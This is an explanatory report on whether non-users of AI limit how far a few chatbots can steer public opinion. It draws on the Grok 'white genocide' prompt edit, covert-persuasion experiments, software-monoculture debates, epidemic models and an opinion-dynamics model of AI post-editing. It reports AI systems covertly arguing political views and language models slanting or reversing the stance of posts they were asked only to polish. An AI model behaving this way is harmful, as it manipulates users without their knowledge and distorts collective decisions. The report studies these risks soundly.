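# Non-users, disabled users and offline communities as a limit on AI influence over whole populations

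## The question and the quantities it turns on

Hundreds of millions of people now get facts, advice and often the wording of what they write from the same few AI systems. A fault or deliberate slant in one of these systems can push many people the same way at once. But a large part of any population does not use a given system, some by choice and some because they cannot. Researchers have not settled whether these non-users limit how far a single system can steer what a whole society believes and does. People who never use a chatbot still talk to people who do, read what they write and vote in the same elections.

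One example of such a push involved Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that anyone on the social network X can summon into a public thread by tagging its account. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. xAI later said that the change was unauthorised and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (Newsday, 2025). Grok then began to answer questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of HBO's streaming service with remarks on a "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are the targets of a racial extermination. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) cites police data in which theft appears to be the motive for the vast majority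 of farm attacks. It also cites a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights group, which found that white South Africans are underrepresented among murder victims.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got the same material back. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answers, because they kept making nearly identical points and chatbot answers normally vary between runs. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts.

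The May edit was poor propaganda, because several of the replies noted that courts reject the claim, and the subject was so out of place that users spotted it at once. More importantly, a single edit changed the answers to people who had nothing in common except that they were asking the same system. Ordinarily, they would not have known about it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties can alter a system prompt at any time, and that users cannot see the change or its effects. Similar incidents occurred in other months. Newsday mentions an instruction in February 2025 to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) covers another episode that July, also after changes to Grok.

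A subtler slant would be harder to detect. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok write background on other people's posts. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model.

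The press reports give no figures for how many people the May replies reached or how many changed their minds. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between 7 March and 28 May 2025, a period that includes the episode. The median reply appeared on a screen only 44 times and drew no likes. In *@GrokSet*, a larger collection that Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) assembled from threads of March to October 2025, Grok's posts averaged about 39 likes. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a great many replies had almost no audience and a small number had a big one. Getting from "one edit altered every answer" to "one edit moved the public" requires several quantities that are easy to confuse.

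### The terms

In this report, a *channel* is an AI system, or several that share the same bias, through which many people get information, advice or wording. Its *reach* is the share of a population that uses it, and a *non-user* is anyone who does not, for whatever reason. A regular ChatGPT user may therefore be a non-user of Grok.

The clause about shared bias makes a large difference to the numbers. The May 2025 edit affected only Grok. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten US adults or fewer use Grok, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT and about a quarter for Google's Gemini. Other biases are shared across companies. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models shifted the opinions in the posts anyway, and models from different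 families shifted them in largely similar directions, perhaps because they learned from much the same internet text. For a bias like this, the channel is all of these systems together, and its reach is the share of people who use any of them.

*Exposure* means encountering the channel's output on the matter at issue, and it can fall far below reach. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8 percent of US adults had used chatbots for that purpose, although about half use them for something. Even a chatbot instructed to raise a subject may not expose users to it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and instructed it to argue unobtrusively against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone)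 whenever a conversation gave it an opening. They paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and expected nearly all of the targeted users to encounter the argument. After five weeks, a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily digest and a set of suggested economic topics to the home page, but by the end of the eighth week 40 percent still had not encountered the argument.

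Non-users can still be exposed to AI output. A person who has never tagged Grok may see a reply that someone else requested. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60 percent of US adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Only 49 percent use chatbots, so at least 11 percent of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Whether these people count as non-users depends on whether the summaries and the chatbots have the same bias.

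The *direct effect* is the average change the channel causes across all its users, including those it never exposed. If an argument moves the people who encounter it by 5 points, and 40 percent of users encounter it, the direct effect is 2 points. *Spillover* is the change the channel causes in non-users through other people, media or institutions. A *collective outcome* is a result that many people produce together, such as an election, a protest or a shared norm.

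Three groups of people may be outside a channel's reach. Some people could use AI but choose not to, out of distrust, concern for their privacy or lack of interest. Disabled people may find that an interface does not work for them, or that the system serves them differently from other users. Whole communities also have no internet connection. The ITU (2025), the United Nations telecommunications agency, counted 2.2 billion people as offline. The groups overlap, and a disabled person whom the system serves badly may still be a user. In that case, the difference is in the direct effect rather than the reach.

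### The average shift

Write r for reach, d for the direct effect, and s for spillover as a fraction of d. A share r of the population moves by d on average, and the remaining share, 1 − r, moves by s × d. Add the two parts and take out the common factor:

average shift = d × [r + (1 − r) × s]

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot, so r = 0.49. As an illustration, assume a channel raises support for a proposal by 2 percentage points among its users. Velez and colleagues' estimates range from 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument to 21 points for one open conversation. If the effect doesn't spill over to non-users, support in the whole population rises by 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 points. If non-users move half as much as users (s = 0.5), it rises by 2 × (0.49 + 0.5 × 0.51) = 1.49 points. If everyone uses the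 channel, it rises by the full 2 points.

Non-users reduce the shift by d × (1 − r) × (1 − s), which is the gap between the full shift and the actual one. This reduction is large only if both 1 − r and 1 − s are large. If 51 percent of people are non-users and there is no spillover, the shift is 51 percent smaller. With the same share of non-users, it is about a quarter smaller at s = 0.5 and no smaller at s = 1.

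The value of s can be negative. If the Grok episode had mainly made non-users laugh at the claim, they would have moved away from it, and the average shift would have been smaller than the users' part alone. At r = 0.49, a backlash among non-users almost as strong as the direct effect (s of about −0.96) would cancel the shift.

The formula describes a single moment, and it simplifies in at least two ways. First, it treats s as independent of r. This is almost certainly wrong, because the more people use a channel, the more often a non-user meets someone who could pass on its influence. Growth in reach may therefore weaken the protection both by leaving fewer non-users and by exposing those who remain to more users. Second, users influence one another. The effect of this on users belongs in d, but an experiment that treats scattered individuals for a few weeks will mostly miss it.

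### From an average to an outcome

Suppose the proposal goes to a referendum in which it needs more than half the votes, and users and non-users vote at the same rate. Before the channel starts promoting it, 49 percent of voters back it. The proposal gets 49.98 percent and fails without spillover, but gets 50.49 percent and passes with s = 0.5. Because the race is so close, a spillover of 2 percent of the direct effect would be enough for it to pass.

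Non-users change the result only where initial support lies in a narrow band, from 48 percent to about 49 when s = 0, and half as wide when s = 0.5. The width of the band equals the protection worked out above. At 45 percent the proposal loses even if every voter uses the channel, and at 49.5 percent it wins even if nothing spills over. The same 0.98 points can therefore decide one vote and have no effect on the next, and nobody could tell which from a survey of chatbot use.

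An election result depends on the sum of individual votes, but other outcomes depend on how a change is spread across people. An average shift of one point on a hundred-point scale could mean that everybody moved by one point, or that one person in fifty moved by fifty. The first would probably bring nobody out to protest, while the second might produce a large demonstration. Changes in norms also depend on *critical mass*, the share of a group that must adopt a behaviour before the rest follow. If a norm tips at 30 percent, a channel that reaches 49 percent of the population has more than enough users to tip it, and the other 51 percent are not numerous enough to prevent this by their numbers alone. But without spillover, the channel would have to get about six in ten of its users to adopt the behaviour, which is very different from moving them by 2 points.

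### Where the views part

No single text founded this debate, and the people whose work bears on it come from different fields. Four views are worth separating.

In computer security, a *monoculture* is a population whose members share one system and therefore its weaknesses. People outside an AI channel are like machines that do not run a faulty program. A fault in the channel does not affect these people, and they can still notice it and object.

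Research on media influence gives a reason to doubt the analogy, because people, unlike machines with different software, pass their opinions on to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with an *opinion-dynamics model*, a mathematical model in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of the people around them. In their model, a slight AI bias in what people post can grow as it spreads through the network.

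Researchers on the *digital divide* (inequality in access to digital technology, the skill to use it or the benefits from it) ask why some people don't use AI. In their view, many of these people are shut out, so they miss the help that others get but are still subject to decisions that users and institutions make with AI advice.

Work on similarity among AI systems suggests that the number of independent systems matters more than the number of non-users. If people consult systems with different biases, those biases partly cancel out, but being able to choose among systems that all lean the same way offers no protection.

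Much of the disagreement is about four points of fact. The first is how many people are outside, and for how long, which determines r. The second is how strong the direct effect is in ordinary use, since a channel that barely influences its own users poses little danger however many people it reaches. The third is the size of the spillover, s, where the security analogy and the media view differ most, because the analogy holds only if s is near zero. The fourth is what share of a population someone must steer to get a given collective outcome, which may be different for a close referendum than for a norm or a protest.

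## The case that non-users limit the damage

The best-developed version of this view is about computers. In September 2003 seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft's dominance of the desktop (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that when nearly all computers run the same operating system, nearly all of them have the same flaws, and a single attack can reach them all. They cited one estimate that Windows accounted for 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

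They worried most about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next through a flaw. Two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, had attacked millions of Windows machines, spreading fast because almost every machine they reached had the flaw they needed. They called this *cascade failure*. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, Dan Geer compared it to disease, because an attack turns a computer from victim into attacker, just as an infected person becomes infectious.

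The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had already urged the European Union to act against software monoculture, although it said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. @stake, a security company with Microsoft among its clients, fired Geer, its chief technology officer, over his part in the report, according to Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*.

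### Redundancy and diversification

Engineers often protect a system by adding spares, which is called *redundancy*. If a hospital's generator has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, a second, independent generator cuts the chance of losing both to 0.01 percent. Geer and colleagues accept that redundancy is a cost-effective defence against random faults. But it doesn't protect against a flaw that every copy shares. If both generators are the same model and that model stalls in extreme cold, both will fail on the same cold night.

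*Diversification* means using different kinds of machines, so that a flaw in one kind stops only those machines. It limits the total loss without making any single machine safer, just as growing several crops limits what a farmer can lose to blight. Geer added in *A Rubicon* (2018) that redundancy makes matters worse against a deliberate attacker, because someone who has found a way into one copy has found a way into all of them.

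People who consult the same AI system do not check a claim independently. If ten friends ask the same chatbot about a rumour, they have in effect checked it once. A non-user who phones someone at the scene adds a second check that does not share the chatbot's faults.

Such a cap is attractive because it works even against faults nobody knows about. An auditor can test a chatbot only for slants the auditor has thought of. Geer (2004) made the same point about software in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* Nobody can patch a flaw that nobody has reported, so the flaw stays open on every machine that has it, and choosing a monoculture amounts to betting that no attacker will find one. The 2003 report therefore proposed that no operating system run on more than 50 percent of the computers in a critical industry or a government, a limit that required no knowledge of particular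 flaws.

### What non-users could contribute

Applied to AI, the argument implies that non-users could be useful in three ways. The simplest is that they limit how many people the AI reaches directly. As long as little of its influence spills over to non-users, this reduces the average shift across the population, whichever way the AI is slanted and whether or not anyone has noticed the slant. The remaining harm can still be serious. Heartbleed, a software flaw, affected only a fraction of merchants' servers, and Geer, writing for Lawfare, did not count it as an internet-scale monoculture, but its costs were still substantial.

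Non-users could also serve as a comparison group. If support for a proposal rises over a year, the cause could be the channel, the economy or a scandal, and a pollster has no way to separate these if everybody uses the channel. But if support rises by 3 points among users and by 1 point among non-users, the news and the economy probably account for the 1 point that both groups share, and the channel may account for the other 2. The pollster has to compare changes rather than levels because users and non-users already differ, in age for example. Even then, the method fails if something else, such as a campaign aimed at young voters, moved one group more than the other.

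This matters most for a slow, subtle slant. *It Is Time to Act* (Geer, 2024), written after a global computer outage, described the highest goal of security engineering as "no silent failure", since nobody can mitigate a failure they don't know about. People notice when their computer crashes, but someone whose opinion has drifted slightly will usually take the new opinion for their own.

In practice the comparison would be difficult. To detect a 2-point difference between the change among users and the change among non-users, with the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of catching a real effect), a pollster who draws fresh samples each time would need about 20,000 people from each group in each of two polls. Spillover makes detection harder because the gap between the groups is d × (1 − s), the direct effect minus the part that non-users have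 picked up. At s = 0.5, a 2-point effect leaves a gap of 1 point, and the pollster needs four times as many people. At s = 1, non-users have moved as far as users, so the comparison shows no gap even though the channel has moved the whole population.

Slants can also be found without comparing users with non-users, and so far they usually have been. Grok's users noticed the "white genocide" replies, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found the abortion slant by testing X's button directly. A comparison group would be most useful for a slant that no tester has thought to look for. If the fault is in one company's system, the users of other systems can serve as the comparison. Non-users are needed only for a bias that all the systems share. As non-users become rarer, they are likely to become less like everyone else, which makes them a worse comparison.

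Finally, non-users preserve knowledge and institutions that do not depend on the channel. In *The Future of Security* (2012), Geer called people who decline to use the internet "rejectionists" and argued that they are a kind of fail-safe for everyone else. He cited the failure of the computer system at Beth Israel hospital in Boston on 13 November 2002, when staff worked on paper for four days. Doctors and laboratory workers over 50 could cope, but most of the others could not.

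The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Geer drew. The staff who coped were not rejectionists, since they used the hospital's computers every day like their colleagues. They managed without the computers because they had learned the job before the computers arrived. Their skill protected the hospital, and people can have such a skill while still using the technology. Never having used a chatbot does not, by itself, make someone good at checking its claims.

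Skills also fade without practice, so in *A Rubicon* Geer asks for an analogue option that people exercise continuously. He points to airline pilots, whose ability to fly by hand declines as the autopilot does more of the flying. In 2013 *Aviation Week* called for crews to log a minimum number of hand-flown take-offs and landings every six months. Geer also argues that society has already paid for the manual methods that still exist, but could not afford to rebuild them once they were gone. The same reasoning would favour keeping some reference librarians, local reporters and doctors in practice at working without AI, even if they use it at other times.

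Writers on global catastrophes have made a more extreme version of this case. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008) that a small refuge could save humanity from extinction if its members survived and could feed themselves afterwards, and suggested filling it with people who already live by hunting or subsistence farming. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, was more doubtful in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), partly because submarines, bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. In this literature, a refuge preserves people who can start again after a catastrophe rather than preventing it, and it works only if the catastrophe does not reach them. A chatbot's influence might not reach an uncontacted people in the Amazon, but it can reach a village without broadband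 through the residents' relatives in the city, the wholesalers they sell to and the national elections they vote in.

Geer conceded a related point in 2012. He wrote that dependence on the internet is transitive, so a person who relies on people who rely on the internet relies on it too. People who refuse to use the internet still depend on it unless they live a pre-industrial life. He thought television was different, since you are unaffected if the people you depend on are dependent on it. That is plausible for a breakdown, because a shop can open when the television is off, but much less plausible for influence, because the shopkeeper may well repeat to customers what was on television.

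### The epidemic threshold

So far non-users have protected mainly themselves. Epidemiology offers the hope that they might protect users as well. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share g of the population is immune, that share of the would-be infections fails, and one case infects only R0 × (1 − g) others. Once this number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. This happens when g exceeds

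1 − 1/R0.

With R0 = 2, the herd immunity threshold is 50 percent. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* puts it at 75 percent for R0 = 4 and 90 percent for R0 = 10. About 95 percent of people need vaccination against measles because it is so contagious, according to *Can the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Confer Natural Immunity against COVID-19?*. Above the threshold, most people who are not immune are protected too, because an outbreak dies out before reaching them.

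If non-use worked like immunity, the 51 percent of US adults who do not use chatbots would be enough to stop any influence with an R0 of up to about 2, which would also protect the other 49 percent. Geer applied this idea to computers in the 2004 debate, with patching in place of vaccination. A year later, *monoculture on the back of the envelope* cited work by Sean Gorman at George Mason University, which found that the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43 percent of the communicating machines. By Geer's rough count, about 30 percent of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35 percent ran Linux. That left Windows with about a third, and Geer put the chance of a cascade among the participants at about zero.

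The formula assumes that everyone has roughly the same number of contacts, but in many real networks a few *hubs* have far more than the rest. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied computer viruses on networks of this kind. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, they found that if such a network is large enough, there is no threshold, and an infection can persist however weakly it spreads. They worked out what this means for immunity in *Immunization of complex networks* (2002).

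The result depends on two averages. Write k for a person's number of contacts, ⟨k⟩ for its average and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of its square. Let λ be the number of times an infection passes along one contact, on average, before the carrier recovers. If the immune people are a random sample, the share needed to stop the infection is

1 − (1/λ) × ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

Squaring rightly gives hubs great weight. A hub has many contacts, so it is more likely than other people to catch the infection, and it then passes the infection on to just as many people.

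In a made-up population where λ = 0.1 and everyone has 20 contacts, each case infects about two others, and 50 percent immunity is enough to stop the spread. If 99 percent of people instead have 10 contacts and the remaining 1 percent have 1,000, the average is still about 20, but ⟨k²⟩ rises from 400 to roughly 10,100, and the share of people who must be immune, if they are chosen at random, rises to 98 percent. Immunity in just the 1 percent with 1,000 contacts, the hubs, would also be enough, because about half of all contacts lead to a hub and the infection can't sustain itself through the rest.

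Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same pattern in simulations. In a network without hubs, the infection disappeared once about 38 percent of members, chosen at random, were immune. In a network with hubs, it survived even when a random 50 percent were immune, but immunising the best-connected 16 percent eliminated it. In a map of part of the real internet, with 6,313 nodes, making a random quarter of the nodes immune reduced the infection by less than half. Only an infinitely large network has no threshold at which random immunisation stops the infection. A finite network has one, but it approaches 100 percent as the network grows.

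Later reviews agree. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) concludes that random immunity reduces infection too slowly to raise the threshold by much. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) describes a way to reach the hubs without knowing who they are, by choosing people at random and immunising one random acquaintance of each. This works because a person with 1,000 acquaintances is far more likely to be chosen than a person with ten.

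This weakens any argument that relies only on the number of non-users. People who are offline because they live somewhere remote, or because no interface suits them, are probably less connected than average, so they may protect others less than a random sample of the same size would. A news editor or popular preacher who doesn't use the channel could protect others as much as thousands of them.

### A worm and a broadcast

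At least at first, a chatbot's influence reaches all its users from the same source. When the xAI employee edited Grok's prompt, everyone who asked got the new answers from Grok, not from another user. The argument so far doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that influence spreads from one victim to the next, as a worm does.

The threshold exists only because infected machines infect others. In the simple model without hubs, where machines can catch the worm again after repair, an R0 of 4 means that three quarters of machines carry the worm at any time if none are immune. If half are immune, half of the rest carry it, and if three quarters are immune, none do. The vulnerable machines become safer as others become immune. But if three quarters of the population cancel their chatbot accounts, the remaining quarter still gets the same slanted answers. Non-users reduce the chatbot's direct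 reach in proportion to their numbers, with no threshold beyond which the remaining users are safe.

Geer and colleagues noted, for a different purpose, that the value of a one-way broadcast grows with the number of listeners, while the value of a two-way network grows with the square of the number of users, because every user can contact every other. Halving a broadcast's audience therefore halves its reach, but halving a network's membership leaves only a quarter of the possible connections. The 50 percent limit on operating systems made sense because worms use those connections. Neither that limit nor Gorman's 43 percent has any special significance for a chatbot's direct influence.

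In network terms, the chatbot is a hub connected to every user, and in this first stage the users are not connected to each other. The theory of targeted immunity therefore implies protecting the hub. Removing a single user helps only a little, whereas correcting the chatbot helps all users at once, as happened when Grok's May replies stopped within a few hours. This assumes that whoever controls the chatbot wants to correct it. If the owner is the source of the slant, reducing the audience may be the only defence left.

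Influence may also spread from person to person in a second stage, which could have a herd-immunity threshold. But a vaccinated person resists the disease whoever carries it, while a non-user avoids only the chatbot and remains fully open to a persuasive friend. Epidemiologists account for an imperfect vaccine by dividing the threshold by the vaccine's efficacy. If not using the chatbot blocked half of the influence, then at R0 = 4, where the threshold is 75 percent, non-users would have to make up 75/0.5 = 150 percent of the population, which is impossible.

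The same difficulty appears in the 2003 report, which notes that non-Microsoft systems also suffer when Microsoft systems are infected. At the 2004 debate, as Krazit reported, Geer said both that unpatched machines could create havoc across the whole internet and that companies on other systems would be protected from attacks on the vulnerable products. The two statements are compatible, because a Mac could not catch a Windows worm but its owner might still be affected by the disruption the worm caused. Diversification removed the direct effect on the Mac but left this spillover.

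### Objections from computer security

Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" in a mailing-list post, *Re* (Ranum, 2005). His main argument, which Geer quoted at length in the 2004 debate, was that no monoculture existed, because two Windows machines have different patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files and so are not really the same system. Geer replied that machines form a monoculture when enough of them share a weakness, even if they are not identical, and that people may not notice they have reached that point until afterwards.

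Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, later agreed with Ranum on this point. His 2010 essay *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* listed three flaws in the original analysis. The first, which Ranum had raised, was that nominally identical systems differ. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent.

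This objection carries over to people, who vary far more than Windows installations do. The same answer about immigration will persuade one user, bore another and annoy a third. But this variety reduces the direct effect, and would do so even if everyone used the channel, so it is a reason to worry less about AI influence, not to rely on non-users. Variety may also protect people less than it protects computers, because a worm carries a fixed set of tricks (Nimda had five), while a chatbot can write a new argument for each person. Central control also gets a message much further than Storm got. The covert argument in Velez and colleagues' experiment eventually reached most of its targets, although this doesn't mean that they accepted it.

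Schneier's next objection was that diversity takes money and skill. A company that runs two operating systems needs experts in both, and one system secured by experts is safer than two that their administrators only half understand. Aucsmith had raised the same objection in 2003, and Scott Charney of Microsoft repeated it in the debate with Geer. Charney's example was Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s. An order to ground the 737 would have stopped the whole airline, but any of its pilots could fly any of its planes, and the company considered the savings worth the risk.

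The drawback is at least as real for people. Southwest took the risk and kept the savings, whereas when a society relies on its non-users as a safeguard, they give up whatever help the AI would have given them and other people get most of the benefit. Those who chose to stay away may not mind, but those who can't afford a connection haven't agreed to the arrangement.

Schneier's last objection was that two varieties are little better than one. South American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and an attacker who needs only one way in can then choose between two sets of flaws. This objection is serious for a worm inside a company network but weaker for a slant in a chatbot, because the harm from a slant depends more on how many people it reaches. If two channels have equal audiences and unrelated biases, a fault in one directly affects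 half as many people as it would if everyone used that channel. The objection is stronger in a close referendum, where slightly shifting half of the voters through either channel may be enough to change the result. Whether competing AI systems have unrelated biases is a separate question.

Securosis, a security firm that reviewed the 2010 exchange, sided with Ranum for a different reason. It argued that the internet was still running after fifteen years of break-ins by hackers because companies had become good at restoring backups and patching flaws. This argument applies poorly to AI influence. People's earlier opinions can't be restored from a backup, and a government does not normally repeat an election because some voters had a biased AI adviser.

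The potato comparison raises the question of what non-users rely on instead, which participants in the security debate had no reason to ask. Geer's rejectionists add diversity only if they rely on diverse alternatives. If they get their information from many newspapers, neighbours, churches and clinics, each source makes its own errors, and no single error reaches all non-users. If most of them watch the same state broadcaster, the country has two large channels, AI and the broadcaster, and most non-users are exposed to the broadcaster's errors.

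## The case that influence reaches non-users through other people

During the 1940 US presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town to learn how people choose a candidate. Few voters changed their minds. Those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that the people who influenced others followed politics in the media more closely than those they influenced. This became the *two-step flow* hypothesis, which holds that ideas pass from the media to attentive "opinion leaders", and from them to people who pay less attention. This account comes from *His Master's Voice*, by Lazarsfeld's student Katz (2022).

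If AI influence travels in the same way, a person who never uses a chatbot can still pick up its slant from friends who do. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde made the same point about newspapers in 1898, writing that people who do not read them but talk to those who do are "forced to follow the groove of their borrowed thoughts".

The Ohio evidence for the second step was weak because it relied on voters' own descriptions of themselves as influential or influenced. Later studies tried to reach both parties to a conversation. In Decatur, Illinois, researchers asked women about food, fashion, films and politics, then looked for the people the women had talked to. Another team studied how doctors in four Midwestern towns took up a new antibiotic. They searched pharmacy records for each doctor's first prescription and asked the doctors to name their closest colleagues. Use of the drug started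 slowly and then rose quickly among doctors whom at least one colleague had named as a friend, but it never rose this way among the isolated doctors. Prescription records are better evidence than memories of conversations, although friends may also adopt a drug together because they were already alike.

In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the early studies and judged that they largely supported the hypothesis while refining it. By the end of his career, he thought it needed several corrections. Two steps are probably too few, and people often influence others on one occasion and follow them on the next. Some people belong to no network, so nothing reaches them this way. Influential people may also lead the resistance to a change, which fits the earlier point that a well-connected non-user can protect many others.

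In the two-step flow, other people can extend a message's reach and weaken it at the same time. The quantity s measures how much of the message survives the second step. For decades, many researchers took the two-step flow as evidence that the media are weak, because friends and neighbours pass on only what suits them. Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, attacked this view as the field's "dominant paradigm", arguing that its followers looked for short-term, measurable changes in individual attitudes and concluded from them that the media are not very important.

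An AI system can also supply the words used in the second step. Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders read the paper and then spoke in their own words, but someone who asks a chatbot to polish a post passes on the chatbot's words and can spread its slant without having been persuaded of anything. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.30 million conversations. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion. The conversations come from public collections and do not represent all users, but they show that political drafting is an ordinary use of these systems.

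### How an edit spreads through a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues built their opinion-dynamics model around this kind of editing. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, in which each person has an initial opinion that never changes and a current opinion that does. At every step, the current opinion becomes a weighted average of the person's own initial opinion and the opinions they hear from their neighbours in the network. An opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). With an AI between the neighbours, the rule is

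xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t).

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's initial opinion and xᵢ(t) is their opinion at step t. The weight λᵢ is i's stubbornness, the share of the average that goes to the initial opinion. It is unrelated to the λ of the epidemic model, and some accounts, such as the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), use λ for susceptibility, the opposite of stubbornness. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to neighbour j, and these weights add up to 1. The term yⱼ(t) is the opinion that j appears to hold. It equals j's own opinion, xⱼ(t), if j writes unaided, and f(xⱼ(t)) if an AI edits j's posts, where f describes how the edit changes the opinion expressed.

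The simplest edit is linear:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν.

The number ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, the only one it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight the edited post gives to the writer's own opinion. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.9, a post that leans against a proposal at 0.4 is edited to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, the middle of the scale.

If everyone uses this AI and has a λ of 0.3, putting f into the update rule makes each person's next opinion 30 percent their own initial opinion, 56 percent their neighbours' true opinions and 14 percent ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor", an extra acquaintance whom everyone shares and whose opinion never changes.

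A single edit moves a post by 1 − m of the distance to ν, here 20 percent. They call the average of this movement over the population's initial opinions the one-off bias. The population can end up moving further than that, because people who read edited posts change their opinions slightly, write their next posts from the changed opinions, and have the AI edit those too. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the long-run shift in average opinion is

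one-off bias × (1 − λ) / [1 − m(1 − λ)].

The numerator is the bias that people take on in the first round, after their stubbornness reduces it. Each later round adds m(1 − λ) times what the previous round added, and the denominator sums this series. The network amplifies the bias when m(1 − λ) > λ, or equivalently when λ < m/(1 + m). Since m is less than 1, this limit is always below one half, so people who give their initial opinions at least half the weight dampen the AI's bias. At m = 0.8, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.44.

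### When only some people use the AI

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove these results for a population in which everyone uses the AI. The figures below, which are not theirs, apply the same linear rule to an invented population in which everyone hears everyone else equally, with λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8. A randomly chosen share of people let the AI edit everything they post, and the rest write for themselves.

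In the long run, the weight people give to each other cancels out, and average opinion settles between the initial average and ν according to their weights. If everyone uses the AI, the initial average has weight 0.30 and ν has weight 0.14, so opinion moves 0.14/(0.14 + 0.30) = 0.318 of the distance to ν. If half use it, the weight of ν falls to 0.07 and opinion moves 0.07/(0.07 + 0.30) = 0.189 of the distance. Halving the number of users therefore still leaves 59 percent of the full shift.

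| Share of people using the AI | Shift, as a fraction of the distance to ν | Percent of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 14% |
| 25% | 0.104 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.189 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.259 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.296 | 93% |
| 100% | 0.318 | 100% |

Non-users move exactly as far as users (s = 1 in the earlier terms) because both groups hear the same mixture of edited and unedited posts. In the table, non-users clearly reduce the shift, although the earlier formula implies that they don't when s = 1. The formula treats the direct effect d as fixed, but in this population d falls as the number of users falls. Non-users add unedited posts to what everyone hears, which protects users as much as non-users, so a person who gives up the AI gains almost no personal protection.

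The first few non-users reduce the shift the least. When one person in ten writes without AI, the shift is only 7 percent smaller than when everyone uses it.

### What the edits do to real posts

The model depends on the AI's edits leaning in one direction, which Tsirtsis and colleagues had found when they asked language models to improve people's posts. They tested 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and feminism, and also asked the models to turn written arguments into posts. A set of five text classifiers scored the opinion in each text before and after the AI changed it.

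Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, shifted the tweets in favour of every topic except atheism. Another model, Llama 3.1, turned a lukewarm feminist tweet with a score of 0.70 into a proud declaration with a score of 0.97.

Some edits reversed the writer's position. When the Gemma model edited anti-feminist tweets, the classifiers scored 61 percent of the results as feminist, while fewer than 1 percent of its edits made the opposite change. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the figures were 19 percent and 1 percent. At least some of these reversals happened because the edit removed the writer's sarcasm. For example, one tweet mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but the edited version sincerely called for climate action. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded such reversals from their main analysis, because few people would publish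 a post that contradicts their own views, and still found the bias.

The models' stated opinions only roughly predicted their edits. The models wrote positively about atheism when asked for a statement on it, but tended to edit tweets against it. An auditor who only asks a chatbot for its opinion could therefore get the direction of its edits wrong.

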